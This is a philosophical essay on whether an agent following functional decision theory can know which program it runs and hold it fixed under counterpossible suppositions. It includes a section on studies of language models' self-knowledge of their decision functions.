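An FDT agent can be built from a procedure f that takes a program's text and a decision situation. The procedure builds a model of the world with a variable for what that program outputs in that situation. It sets the variable to each option in turn, works out the expected utility, and returns the best option. By Kleene's recursion theorem, some program applies f to its own text, so the variable in its model stands for its own output.

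Yudkowsky and Soares, citing Kleene, call this kind of self-reference harmless. If the program instead tried to fill in the variable by running a copy of itself, that copy would start another, and none would ever finish.

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) introduced UDT by asking the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its source code S and a string X that represents all its memories and sensory data, and it has to choose an output string Y. It therefore starts with its own source code and all its evidence, but not its output.

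Kleene's theorem shows that programs with accurate descriptions of themselves exist, but not that the file on the robot's disk is accurate. Even if a program was built by Kleene's method, its self-description can become inaccurate later. If an engineer changes the instructions without changing the quoted half, the program will keep producing its old text.

### Whether a machine computes one function in particular

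A robot can know which function its hardware computes only if there is a fact about this. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) argues that there is no such fact until someone chooses an interpretation. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. Given 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336.

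If the minus sign means the same abroad as here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and reverses its sign, so the two machines run different algorithms. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines whether they run the same algorithm. A physical process computes a particular function only relative to an interpretation of its inputs and outputs, and he considers the choice of interpretation arbitrary.

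In Newcomb's problem, this would make FDT's advice depend on how we interpret the predictor's simulation. The agent should take one box if the simulation counts as running her algorithm, and both if it counts as running a different one. The argument also applies to a single agent. If there is no fact about which function the robot's hardware computes, then δ̂ does not pick out a particular function, and the robot cannot learn which one it runs by reading its code.

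One commenter on the post replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that every answer from one can be translated into an answer from the other, and that FDT requires only this. If a simulation answered in French, the agent could still match her "one-box" to its "une boîte". She and the simulation also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but none of these affects what goes into the box.

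This seems a good answer, at least for Newcomb's problem. The predictor has to read the simulation's answer before she can decide whether to fill the box, and the translation that matters is the one she uses. FDT also doesn't need the two systems to give the same answer. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who copies the agent's move 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. They think the agent should treat the opponent's move as depending on the agent's own algorithm and a source of randomness. An opponent who always did the opposite would be like the foreign calculator, and just as easy to account for.

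Translation does not answer a further objection from MacAskill. Most accounts of computation in physical systems map physical states to computational ones, and there are many ways to do this, so a single process may run many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to be isomorphic to FDT's algorithm, an agent who supposed a different output would also have to suppose a different economy, although the economy has nothing to do with her choice. The more translations we allow, the more of these accidental copies there will be.

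Abram Demski, who defends theories of this family, agreed with MacAskill that accidental copies are one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account of computation, and that a successful account would have to exclude them. But he thinks other theories need such an account too. Anyone who holds that suffering consists in certain computations, for example, must assume there is a fact about which computations an organism carries out. This argument will not persuade people who reject computational theories of mind, and for everyone else it shows only that FDT shares the problem with other theories.

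Demski also suggested that suppositions about algorithms could be subjective, as an agent's probabilities already are. There would then be no objective fact for the agent to get right, though he conceded that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. On this view, "I run δ" would be partly a decision about how to model oneself. An agent could be certain of it, but reading its source code would no longer justify that certainty.

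Yudkowsky and Soares say they are agnostic about what computations are, and that they speak of several systems sharing a function only to simplify their explanation. This does not answer MacAskill, because their verdicts depend on which systems count as sharing the function.

Source code helps with the part of the objection that concerns a single agent, because a programmed robot comes with an interpretation. The rules of the language determine what the text means, the compiler translates the text into hardware states, and the wiring makes one output close the gripper on one box and another output close it on both. Someone could invent an interpretation on which the hardware computes something else, but the engineers built the robot to conform to the ordinary one, and its choices take effect through the same wiring. The robot's code does not determine which predictors or economies compute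 the same function. FDT also requires an answer to that question, but a robot could know its own δ without one.

### The smoker who cannot tell which program is hers

Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the lesion problem shows how FDT can work for an agent, here a smoker, who cannot tell which of two decision functions she runs. People with the lesion love smoking and have a 99% chance of dying of lung cancer, compared with 1% for people without it. Smoking does not affect anyone's risk. Survival is worth $1,000,000, and smoking is worth $1,000 to people with the lesion and −$1 to people without it.

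Call the decision function of people with the lesion f₁ and that of people without it f₂. The woman in the example has the lesion, so she runs f₁. Let p be her probability that she has the lesion, and q her probability that f₂ outputs smoking. When she supposes that f₁ outputs smoking, her expected utility is

p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000).

When she supposes that f₁ outputs abstaining, it is

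p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000).

The $10,000 comes from a 1% chance of surviving with the lesion, and the $990,000 comes from a 99% chance of surviving without it. The second half of each sum is the same because f₂ controls what she does if she does not have the lesion, so the supposition about f₁ makes no difference there. She counts smoking as worth $1,000 in both halves because she calculates with the desires she actually has, though she is not aware what they are.

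The two totals differ by p × $1,000, so she smokes as long as p is above zero. For example, if p is 0.3 and q is 0, the totals are $696,300 and $696,000. Someone without the lesion makes the corresponding calculation about f₂ and finds that smoking would lower the total by (1 − p) × $1, so f₂ outputs "abstain" and q should be 0.

The woman can know the definitions and outputs of both functions without knowing what she will do. If she then finds herself smoking, she can infer that she has the lesion.

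Given her desires, Kocurek's formula would favor smoking by the full $1,000, because it uses the value of smoking in every state when she supposes that her function outputs smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares get p × $1,000 because their model has a separate variable for her act, which follows f₁ only if she has the lesion. Their method combines a supposition about one particular function with uncertainty about whether the agent runs it. However, it requires the agent to have a list of candidate functions with a probability for each, and the supposition is still impossible whenever f₁ does not have the supposed output.

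The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1984 that the problem is contrived once fully spelled out, because the agents have to choose without knowing their own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree and recommend that philosophers abandon the problem. If Kocurek is right about people, they normally don't know how they decide, though it may be unusual for them not to know their own desires.

### What people know about their own algorithms

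Kocurek thinks that most agents have no introspective access to how they make decisions. People are uncertain which algorithm they use and which they would use in other circumstances. He argues that their calculations of expected utility should reflect this uncertainty, which they do on the de dicto reading but not on the de re reading.

Dai raised a similar problem for his own theory in a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. UDT assumes that an agent has its source code and inputs as strings of symbols, which makes the relation between its decisions and those of other agents a well-defined mathematical problem. People have no such strings, and Dai lists how they should reason about these relations as one of the theory's unsolved problems.

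Kocurek allows that there may be exceptions, such as a person who learns her decision algorithm through years of therapy. Therapy seems unlikely to teach her a function in his sense, which assigns a value to every option in every decision situation. She might learn that she gives in to people who remind her of her mother, but many functions fit that description.

Another of his examples is a person who learns her algorithm from a series of invasive brain scans. A complete scan would be something like source code. She would have the text and good reason to think it was running, but someone would still have to work out which function the billions of connections compute.

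Kocurek's remaining example is a decision theorist who finds the arguments for a theory so convincing that she is certain she would use it whatever it recommended. The patient and the person in the scanner have learned only which algorithm they actually use, not what they would do if its outputs were different. Unlike them, she also has a one-line definition of her function.

The theorist is probably wrong about herself, though. MacAskill writes that he does not run CDT, EDT or FDT, because his brain could not handle the calculations, and that he nearly always follows rough heuristics instead. The theorist presumably can't handle the calculations either. She can still satisfy Counterfactual Robustness, because it concerns only her probabilities. She would then choose as if a predictor had studied FDT's formula, when it had actually studied her habits.

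### What language models know about theirs

If an artificial agent is a short program that someone wrote by hand, it could learn which function it runs by reading its code. A large language model, however, consists of a fairly short program and billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it on examples. How it chooses depends almost entirely on the weights.

In ordinary use, a model receives text and cannot see its weights. Suppose a model working as an agent could read the file that contains them, and had good evidence that this was the file in use. It could then define δ as the function these numbers specify, and be certain that it runs δ. (Most systems also choose their words partly at random, so the random numbers would have to count as part of the input.) But it could not tell by looking at the numbers how δ weighs one consideration against another, or whether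 a predictor's notes were a good model of δ. The engineers who trained it have the same file and cannot simply read these things off it either.

A model might instead know how it decides without looking at its weights, as people sometimes do. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this by training decision functions into two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and asking the models to describe them. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. For each character, they drew five random numbers between −100 and 100 to set the importance of five attributes, such as ceiling height. The character always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. This rule is a decision algorithm in Kocurek's sense, although it covers only one kind of choice.

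The models trained on 50 choices by each character and never saw the numbers. The researchers estimated from later choices how much importance each model gave to each attribute, and in separate conversations asked the models to report it. The reports correlated with the estimates at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos does not explain the result. After further training on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

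The models had therefore learned something about their own decision functions that nobody had told them, but they were still far from knowing exactly what those functions were. Even a correlation of 0.75 leaves more than two-fifths of the variation in the numbers unexplained.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, got a much less favourable result for dispositions that no experimenter had trained into the models. They ran nine behavioural tests on twelve model versions from six laboratories. In one, they measured how often a model abandoned correct answers in each subject when a user objected, and asked the model to predict these rates. Across all nine tests, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was only 0.04 when the models were given a description of the situation. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

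Yet the models did about as well, at 0.28, when the researchers asked how "capable AI agents in general" would behave on the same questions. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better, at 0.35. Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models relied on a theory of AI assistants in general and described themselves too favourably.

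The two experiments tested different kinds of self-knowledge. A model could know roughly how much importance it gives to ceiling height and still be unable to predict how often it will yield to an objection about chemistry. For FDT, an agent would need to know a function that covers both. An earlier test focused directly on decision rules, having models predict which rule they would use in scenarios where two applied equally well. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their predictions were only marginally better than chance.

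Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training changed that behaviour. A trained model was partly describing the model it used to be, much like an agent with an out-of-date copy of its source code.

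## Whether the agent would still run the same program if its choice were different

Suppose a household robot has an up-to-date copy of its source code and is certain that it runs δ. It faces Newcomb's problem, and δ outputs one-boxing. The robot reasons, "I am certain that I run δ, so if I had chosen two-boxing, I would still have been running δ." Anyone who treats access to source code as a reason to accept Counterfactual Robustness needs an inference like this one. Kocurek does not explain how the access would support the principle.

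### From certainty to certainty under a supposition

In symbols, the robot goes from P(δ̂ = δ) = 1 to P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ̂(Δ, x) = two-boxing) = 1. This inference can fail because supposing something, which the double bar denotes, need not preserve certainty. Conditioning, written with a single bar, would preserve it as long as the robot gave two-boxing some probability.

Say the robot's engineers might have installed CDT, which outputs two-boxing. The robot has read its code, so it gives probability 0 to their having done so. When it supposes that its algorithm outputs two-boxing, it has to move all of its probability to situations where that is true. If the closest of these are the ones where the engineers installed CDT, the robot's probability of running δ drops from 1 to 0. The inference then has a true premise and a false conclusion, so it is invalid.

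A further premise might support the claim that the robot would still run the same program, δ, if it took both boxes. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) states a rule that causal decision theorists accept: if an agent is certain that a state is causally independent of her options, supposing an option does not change the probability of that state. The robot's code was on its disk before the choice came up, and nothing the robot does now can change what was there. So if the robot supposes that its arm takes both boxes, it should remain certain that it runs δ. It can imagine that δ outputs one-boxing as usual, but a slipping motor or a misfiring circuit makes the arm take both boxes.

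This may be why the robot's inference sounds right. "If I had chosen two-boxing" can mean "if I had taken both boxes", and then the conclusion follows if the choice cannot affect the code. But under FDT the robot supposes a different output, not a different movement, and a misfiring circuit can change only the movement. For the output to be two-boxing, either δ must have an output that it cannot have or the robot must run something else. The causal rule does not settle which, because the function the robot runs determines the output, so the output isn't a later event that leaves the program as it was.

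### Whether a possible situation is always closer than an impossible one

Philosophers who think some counterpossibles are false often add impossible situations to the possible ones and rank them all by closeness to the actual situation. Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, developed such an account and suggested the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, under which any possible situation is closer to the actual one than any impossible situation is. French (2024), in *Reflection*, expresses the condition as a rule of logic: if A is possible and B is necessary, then B would be true if A were true. Applying this rule to the robot gives a short argument against the de dicto half of Counterfactual Robustness.

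1. The robot's algorithm could have output two-boxing, since the robot could have run CDT.
2. Necessarily, δ does not output two-boxing, since it outputs one-boxing.
3. If the robot's algorithm had output two-boxing, δ still would not have done so, by the rule.
4. If the robot's algorithm had output two-boxing, it would not have been δ.

Line 4 draws a consequence inside the supposition, which French's logic permits whenever the if-clause is possible. A robot that is certain of lines 1 and 2 should therefore assign probability 0 to running δ on this supposition, whereas the de dicto half requires probability 1. Nolan's condition thus implies the opposite of what the principle requires, at least for a robot that could have had another program and knows what its own program outputs.

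The case for the condition is partly intuitive. Nolan writes that "the heavens will fall before (correct) logic fails us". Someone who says he couldn't walk if he had no legs is not considering situations in which he both has and lacks legs, or in which walking is a mathematical operation.

French also argues that Nolan's condition is useful. Critics such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson complain that if some counterpossibles are false, the logic of counterfactuals becomes too weak for everyday use. If kangaroos would fall over without tails, we can normally infer that whatever follows from their falling over would also be true. Impossible situations threaten this inference because a statement can be true in them while its consequences are false. Nolan's condition makes the inference safe whenever the if-clause is possible, as it is here, since kangaroos could have lacked tails. French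 proves that every theorem of a standard logic in which all counterpossibles are true has a counterpart in a logic that allows false ones, where the counterpart adds the condition that the if-clause is possible.

FDT's proponents have a particular reason to welcome this result. Their de re reading requires some counterpossibles to be false, and they presumably also want to keep reasoning normally about ordinary counterfactuals, such as those about kangaroos. Nolan's condition allows both, but if they accept it, they have to give up the de dicto half of Counterfactual Robustness.

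They could instead reject the condition, which Nolan offered only as a conjecture about how people judge closeness. One of his doubts concerns intuitionistic logic, which rejects the classical law that every statement or its negation is true. He considers a case in which experts come to prefer it as a basis for mathematics, and it leads them to discoveries and technologies they would otherwise have missed. An open-minded believer in classical logic might say that intuitionistic logic would then turn out to be correct, even though she believes it cannot be. Nolan admits that the example may be defective, because she may only mean that the discoveries would be evidence for intuitionistic logic. He still suspects that people sometimes treat a slightly impossible situation as closer than a very bizarre possible one.

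*Counterpossibles and Similarity* (Vander Laan, 2004) gives a counterexample in which a student writes a program that looks for proofs in a formal system. She adds a command to print a message if the program proves the system's Gödel sentence, which in effect states that the system cannot prove it. Her instructor says the command is superfluous because, if the program executed it, the system would have proved something it can't prove. The if-clause is possible, since a faulty computer might print anything, but the then-clause is impossible. If the instructor is right, an impossible situation in which the program works as written is closer to the actual one than any possible situation in which the message appears.

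French thinks that an existing reply answers all these counterexamples. Even if the instructor's remark is true, it gives Counterfactual Robustness only limited support. She does hold the program fixed and let mathematics vary, as the principle requires. But she is explaining what this program can do, and the possible situations she ignores are mainly malfunctions. If the student had asked what would be on the disk if it held a working program that prints the message, the natural answer would have been "a different program".

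### A robot that has not yet worked out its output

Line 2 of the argument against the de dicto half relies on the fact that δ outputs one-boxing. A robot that is still deliberating doesn't know this. It may be certain that it runs δ but assign probability 0.7 to δ outputting one-boxing and 0.3 to two-boxing.

The robot now supposes that its algorithm outputs two-boxing. If δ does output two-boxing, the supposition is already true and the robot is running δ. If δ outputs one-boxing, then by Nolan's condition the robot runs another program in the closest situations where the supposition holds. The robot's probability of running δ on this supposition is therefore 0.3. On the supposition that its algorithm outputs one-boxing, the probability is 0.7. Counterfactual Robustness requires both probabilities to be 1.

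In general, if the robot is certain that it runs δ, could have run other programs and respects Nolan's condition, then

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂ outputs a) = P(δ outputs a).

While the robot doesn't know what δ will output, it comes closer to satisfying the principle for the option it will not choose. As it becomes more confident that δ outputs one-boxing, the probability it assigns to still running δ, supposing it two-boxes, falls towards 0.

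The deliberating robot can easily miss this, because conditioning gives a different answer. If it learned that its algorithm outputs two-boxing, it would rightly conclude that δ outputs two-boxing, because it is certain that it runs δ. While the robot considers both outputs possible, "if my algorithm outputs two-boxing, then δ does" is a correct indicative conditional, but the corresponding counterfactual does not follow from it. Once the robot finishes its calculation and assigns two-boxing probability 0, it can no longer condition on two-boxing in the usual way, because that would require dividing by zero.

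A defender of the principle might suggest that the robot should judge closeness by what it has not yet ruled out. It has ruled out that it runs CDT but not that δ outputs two-boxing, so it would keep δ as its program and let the output vary. This seems reasonable in the middle of a calculation, but it gives no guidance at the end, when the robot has ruled out both possibilities.

### A program that its makers chose for its outputs

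Nolan's condition does not settle the de re half of Counterfactual Robustness, because that half's supposition is true in no possible situation. But this half can still fail for another reason, as in the earlier example of the engineer with a backup program. Suppose a company chooses its robots' program by testing candidates on a simulated Newcomb's problem, and there is a 5% chance that it would have installed δ even if δ had failed the test by two-boxing. Then, on the supposition that δ outputs two-boxing, the robot's probability of running δ is only 0.05.

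FDT has the robot vary the predictor's forecast because the predictor's model computes the same function as the robot. The copy of δ tested in the company's laboratory also computed that function, so if a supposed change in δ's output changes the forecast through subjunctive dependence, it changes the test result too. A failed test would then have caused a different program to be on the robot's disk. The robot's output today can causally affect neither the completed test nor the forecast, so a follower of FDT who lets the forecast change while keeping the installation fixed needs some other reason for treating them differently.

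The objection has more force if the company checked only how well the robot folds laundry. We can suppose that a function has a different output for one input and the same outputs for all others, so a different output in Newcomb's problem need not have changed the company's decision to install the program. So whether the de re half is plausible depends on why the makers installed the program and which situations they checked. It is most plausible for a choice that nobody tested or thought about in advance.

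Training a language model involves similar selection. Developers adjust the weights to bring the model's outputs on the training examples closer to what they want. If a function had given worse outputs on those examples, training would probably have moved the weights away from it. Even a model that knew exactly which function it computes would have reason to think that if its outputs on examples like these had been different, its developers would have ended up with a different function.

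The same applies to a robot built by people who accept FDT. Kocurek describes FDT's proponents as taking the problem cases to show that EDT and CDT were wrong, then looking for a theory that gave the right results. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem is one of those results. If FDT had recommended two-boxing, they would presumably have kept looking, and a robot built on their advice would be running whatever theory they found.

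### Taylor's proposal that the code depends on the policy

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, argues that an agent that has read its own code should not hold its program fixed. In her example, a robot learns that its source code is A. It can do X or Y, and it does X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A outputs X. The robot would still like to say that it could have done Y. But if it imagines that A outputs Y, it imagines a contradiction, because computation determines A's output for given observations.

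Taylor's solution starts from the robot's policy, which maps each possible observation to an action. One program cannot produce two different policies. If the robot's policy had been to do Y on seeing the code A, its code would have been different, say B, and it would have seen B when it looked. On this view, the robot made a mistake by considering a different action while holding fixed the code it had read.

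This treats the source code like the full box in the transparent Newcomb problem. When an FDT agent in that problem supposes that it responds differently to a full box, the box can be empty in the imagined case. Similarly, when Taylor has the robot suppose that it responds differently to reading A, the robot could read B instead. What the robot would do next depends on its policy for reading B.

We normally assume that what an agent has seen so far can depend on its past actions, but not on what it would do in future. Taylor rejects this assumption, because the code the robot sees depends on its whole policy, including its responses to things it will never see. She accepts that this makes such problems harder to analyse, but prefers it to her other alternative, which uses material conditionals. Her proposal directly denies the de dicto half of Counterfactual Robustness, since the robot is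 certain that it runs A and equally certain that it would not have been running A if its algorithm had output Y.

Demski objected that Taylor had only moved the difficulty, because a situation in which the code is B may conflict with how the programmers came to write A. Taylor replied that the robot should then suppose that they wrote B and that something earlier led them to do so. The difference might eventually trace back to a random event or the initial conditions of the universe. She expected no contradiction in these suppositions, whereas supposing that A outputs Y is contradictory from the start.

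Demski also worried that such situations would be too unlike the real one to guide action. For example, a robot might repeatedly choose between a left path, which always gives a reward of 10, and a right path, which gives 5, and learn to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a program that goes right despite this experience. Perhaps such programs mostly exist in universes where choices like this are very rare and the right path would probably give 100. The robot would then go right and get 5.

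Taylor answered that holding the program fixed is at least as strange. If we know that a program maximises its reward, it's hard to imagine it going right when going left obviously gives more reward. It's much easier to imagine that the robot had a different goal, or was not a maximiser at all.

Demski developed the objection with a series of programs that normally go left but have an exception. The Nth program goes right if it has made at least N choices and has gone right in at most 1/N of them. Suppose a tenth of these programs are lucky, meaning that they exist in universes with much higher rewards than the real one. The robot can expect to find a lucky program by about the tenth. Once the robot has gone left more than 90% of the time, the lucky program would go right, so going right looks very attractive. The robot goes right until its share of left turns falls below 90% again, and it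 never learns to go left consistently. Demski acknowledged that he was guessing at how such a robot would reason.

Taylor conceded that the case resembles the smoking problem and that her proposal has a lot in common with EDT, since both treat an agent's choice as bearing on what sort of agent it is. Demski came to find her proposal more plausible, though he still expected it to fail on this problem.

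Demski's objection seems to depend on how the robot picks the alternative program. He has it consider the most probable universe in which its program goes right. Conditioning would do the same, and discovering that one runs a strange program may well be evidence of a strange universe. Another participant in the discussion proposed a smaller change, in which B is exactly like A except that it outputs Y in this one situation, and Taylor accepted this as a specific version of her idea. The robot at the fork can then imagine the same universe with a slightly edited program. The right path still yields 5, so the robot goes left. This version avoids Demski's lucky universes, though the robot still runs a different program. It also narrows the choice of B, which Taylor agreed her proposal leaves open. But it brings back Demski's first worry, because the programmers wrote A and the disk now contains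 B.

### The comparison with choice under determinism

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about people in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature together settle every act. If a woman keeps her hand down, the past or the laws would have had to be different for her to have raised it. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, contrasts two views. David Lewis kept the past the same until shortly before the act and allowed a small "miracle", a violation of the actual laws. Others keep the laws and let the whole past differ, perhaps only slightly. For the robot, the installed program corresponds to the past, and mathematics corresponds to the laws. Counterfactual Robustness keeps the program and breaks the mathematics, whereas Taylor keeps the mathematics and changes the program. Breaking the mathematics is more drastic than breaking the laws of nature,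 because most philosophers think those laws, unlike mathematics, could have been different. Even in the dispute about determinism, Adam Elga assumes, as Fusco explains, that some combinations keep a probability of 0 under any supposition. For example, it can't be that certain laws hold, that the past and those laws together entail that the woman raises her hand, and that she keeps it down. Counterfactual Robustness gives a probability of 1 to something just as impossible.

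Kment argues that CDT goes wrong on either view. His case against small miracles uses a bet devised by Arif Ahmed, in which a woman who is certain of determinism can raise her hand or keep it down. If the past and the actual laws entail that she keeps it down, raising it wins $10 and keeping it down wins $1. If they don't, raising it costs $1 and keeping it down costs $10. CDT with small miracles values raising her hand $9 more highly, whatever she thinks the past entails, yet she is certain that she will lose $1 if she raises it and win $1 if she doesn't. CDT gets this bet right if it keeps the laws and lets the past differ, but it then goes wrong on Kment's own variant, which depends on the actual past and whatever the laws are. He concludes that an agent who is certain of a fact, and certain that her decision has no causal effect on it, should remain certain of it whichever option she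 supposes. The robot's choice affects neither which program its engineers installed nor what δ outputs, so a robot that is certain of both facts must hold both fixed under this rule. It then has no consistent way to suppose that its algorithm outputs two-boxing. Kment would have an agent evaluate each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it. A robot that has not worked out its output can do this by assuming that δ outputs two-boxing, which amounts to conditioning. His rule therefore supports holding the program fixed only while the robot does not need to suppose anything it knows to be impossible.

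### The best case for holding the program fixed

A better argument for Counterfactual Robustness starts from what the robot is trying to find out. Which counterfactuals we accept depends on what we hold constant. In Quine's example, one sentence says that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been a commander in the Korean War, and another says that he would have used catapults. Following Lewis, Vander Laan holds that the first is true in a conversation where we hold constant the weapons that commanders in Korea knew about, and the second in a conversation where we hold constant the weapons that Caesar knew about. Listeners tend to adopt whichever standard makes the speaker's remark true.

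The robot can likewise hold constant either the mathematics or its program when it considers what would happen if its algorithm output two-boxing. While it deliberates, it is running δ, and it wants to know which result of this calculation would be best. If it imagines that its engineers installed CDT, it is considering a different calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent consider a different conclusion of "this very decision process", so a robot that follows them has a reason to hold its program constant. Nolan's condition need not rule this out, since Nolan allows that we could choose to count some impossible situations as closer than some possible ones. Holding the program constant also preserves the robot's link to any twin that runs a copy of it.

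By reading its source code, the robot can learn exactly what to hold constant. A person who tries to hold her way of deciding constant has only a vague idea of what it is. But the robot's reason for holding the program constant comes from the purpose of its deliberation, or from how its designers decided it should deliberate, and not from the code.

Vander Laan also discusses a rival account of context, on which it adds unspoken words to the if-clause. The robot would then be supposing that its algorithm outputs two-boxing and is still δ, so it would be certain that it was running δ only because it had supposed so. On this account, the robot has replaced a possible supposition with an impossible one and has not discovered anything about what would happen if its algorithm had a different output.

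The argument from context is weaker when the makers chose the program for its outputs. The robot could disregard what the company would have done if δ had failed the test, but it cannot disregard everything that happened before its choice, because it needs the predictor's forecast to vary with that choice. The fact that the robot is deliberating as δ is a reason to assume it would still run δ, but it does not explain why a supposed change in δ's output should change the predictor's forecast and not the company's decision to install δ.

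An engineer deciding what to install is comparing programs, so when she considers what would happen if the robot's algorithm output two-boxing, she naturally imagines installing a program that two-boxes, which is possible. A robot that can rewrite its own code before the predictor examines it is in much the same position.

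## Reasoning from an output the program cannot give

A robot that satisfies Counterfactual Robustness keeps its program fixed when it considers a different output, so it has to work out what would happen if that program gave an output it cannot give. Kocurek argues that philosophers already have several accounts of how to do this, though he leaves open which suits FDT best.

### If every counterpossible is true

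On the standard accounts of counterfactuals, every statement would be true if δ had an output it cannot have. Some philosophers accept this. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, compares the claim that whales would behave differently if they were fish with the claim that they would behave just as they do now. The two claims seem incompatible, but whales are mammals by nature, so on the standard accounts both are true. According to Kocurek's survey, Williamson explains that we resist this because we normally treat "if A, then B" and "if A, then C" as incompatible whenever B and C are, a rule of thumb that misleads us only when A is impossible.

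The table applies this view to FDT's formula in Newcomb's problem. For the output that δ actually gives, the probabilities are the usual 0.99 and 0.01. On the supposition that δ gives the output it cannot give, both states get probability 1.

| | If δ in fact outputs one-boxing | If δ in fact outputs two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one-boxing | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 | 1 × $1,000,000 + 1 × $0 = $1,000,000 |
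| Value of two-boxing | 1 × $1,001,000 + 1 × $1,000 = $1,002,000 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |

In both columns, the option that δ does not output has the higher value. But a robot that follows FDT outputs the option with the higher value, so neither column can be true of it, and the formula has no consistent answer.

Kocurek's survey also describes the reverse view, on which every counterpossible is false, though he has found nobody who holds it. Both states then get probability 0 on the impossible supposition, so the impossible option is worth $0. The formula therefore favors whichever option δ outputs, whether that is one-boxing or two-boxing.

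Williamson's view is about what ordinary counterfactuals mean, and FDT's proponents don't have to use them in their theory. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the situations an agent imagines as tools for evaluating actions, like notes on scratch paper. A robot could use some other rule to work out what happens in those situations, as long as the rule doesn't make everything true.

The rule also has to differ from the one mathematicians follow in proofs by contradiction. As Schwarz points out, a mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime accepts whatever follows, including a contradiction, and then rejects the supposition. A robot that reasoned this way could derive both that the box is full and that it is empty. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a recent blog post, suggests that the robot could use this by discarding any output from which everything follows, which would leave only the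 output FDT recommends. The post presents the idea as speculative. Even if it worked, the robot would find its output without comparing the results of its options, and FDT is a theory of how to make that comparison.

To see how the other accounts work, suppose engineers meant a robot to follow FDT but misplaced a decimal point. Its δ values two-boxing at $11,000 and one-boxing at $9,900 instead of $990,000, so it outputs two-boxing. The conditional "if δ output one-boxing, the opaque box would probably be full" is therefore a counterpossible, and FDT's proponents want it to be true.

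### Closeness among impossible situations

Many philosophers follow Nolan in ranking impossible situations by closeness alongside possible ones. On this approach, "if δ output one-boxing, the box would be full" is true provided that the box is full in all the closest situations where δ outputs one-boxing. In one such situation, the predictor's copy of δ also outputs one-boxing and the box is full. In another, the robot takes one box, but the predictor's copy still outputs two-boxing and the box is empty.

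The situation with the empty box probably resembles the actual one more in its physical details, while the situation with the full box preserves the agreement between two computations of the same function. FDT's proponents need the situation with the full box to be closer to the actual one. The approach allows that ranking but gives no reason for it.

It also leaves the robot with very little logic for reasoning about counterfactuals. Kocurek and Jerzak prove in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* that without restrictions on closeness and on what can be true in impossible situations, no valid inferences depend on the meaning of counterfactuals. Suppose the robot accepts that if δ output one-boxing, the predictor would forecast this and the box would be full. The robot could not infer that the box would be full if δ output one-boxing, because "B and C" can be true in an impossible situation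 where C is not.

Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, offer a remedy that separates impossible situations that obey classical logic from those that break it. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but we can still reason classically about what would follow if it had atomic number 50, for instance that it would still be a metal. In their system, if a supposition is consistent with classical logic, the closest situations where it is true obey that logic.

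One could treat a false statement of arithmetic in the same way, since the laws of logic alone do not determine which of two numbers is larger. The robot could then reason normally about the predictor and the box, but some part of arithmetic, or of the definition of δ, would have to fail in the situation it imagines. If 9,900 were larger than 11,000, subtracting 9,900 from both would make 0 larger than 1,100, and a full box might no longer be worth more than an empty one.

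*Contaminated Worlds Theory* makes a similar point about 6288 + 1048. If the sum were not 7336, addition might have an exception for these two numbers, it might be a different operation throughout, or "1048" might stand for another number. Each possibility has different consequences.

### Setting a variable in a graph

Yudkowsky and Soares considered an operator that would take any mathematical statement and return the agent's probabilities as they would be if it were true. They did not know how to define one. Instead, they assume that the agent has a graph G whose arrows show what varies with what, including mathematical facts. An agent with probabilities P and observations x then chooses

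FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Here "do" means setting a variable directly, and E(V | …) is the expected utility after the change. The expression inside the "do" brackets is just a variable name in the agent's model.

The model of the robot with the misplaced decimal point could consist of four equations:

1. Output = the option to which δ assigns the higher value.
2. Act = Output.
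3. Forecast = Output with probability 0.99, and the other option with probability 0.01.
4. Box = full if Forecast is one-boxing, and empty otherwise.

To suppose that δ outputs one-boxing, the robot deletes equation 1, sets Output to one-boxing and recomputes the rest. The box is then full with probability 0.99. No contradiction arises, because only equation 1 recorded what δ actually does. If the robot sets Output to two-boxing, its actual value, no other value changes. Sjölander calls this property consistency.

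This procedure is easy for a machine to carry out and gives the verdict FDT's proponents want. However, the robot has to disregard something it learned by reading its source code. If another part of its model contains the definition of δ, the robot can derive from it that Output is two-boxing.

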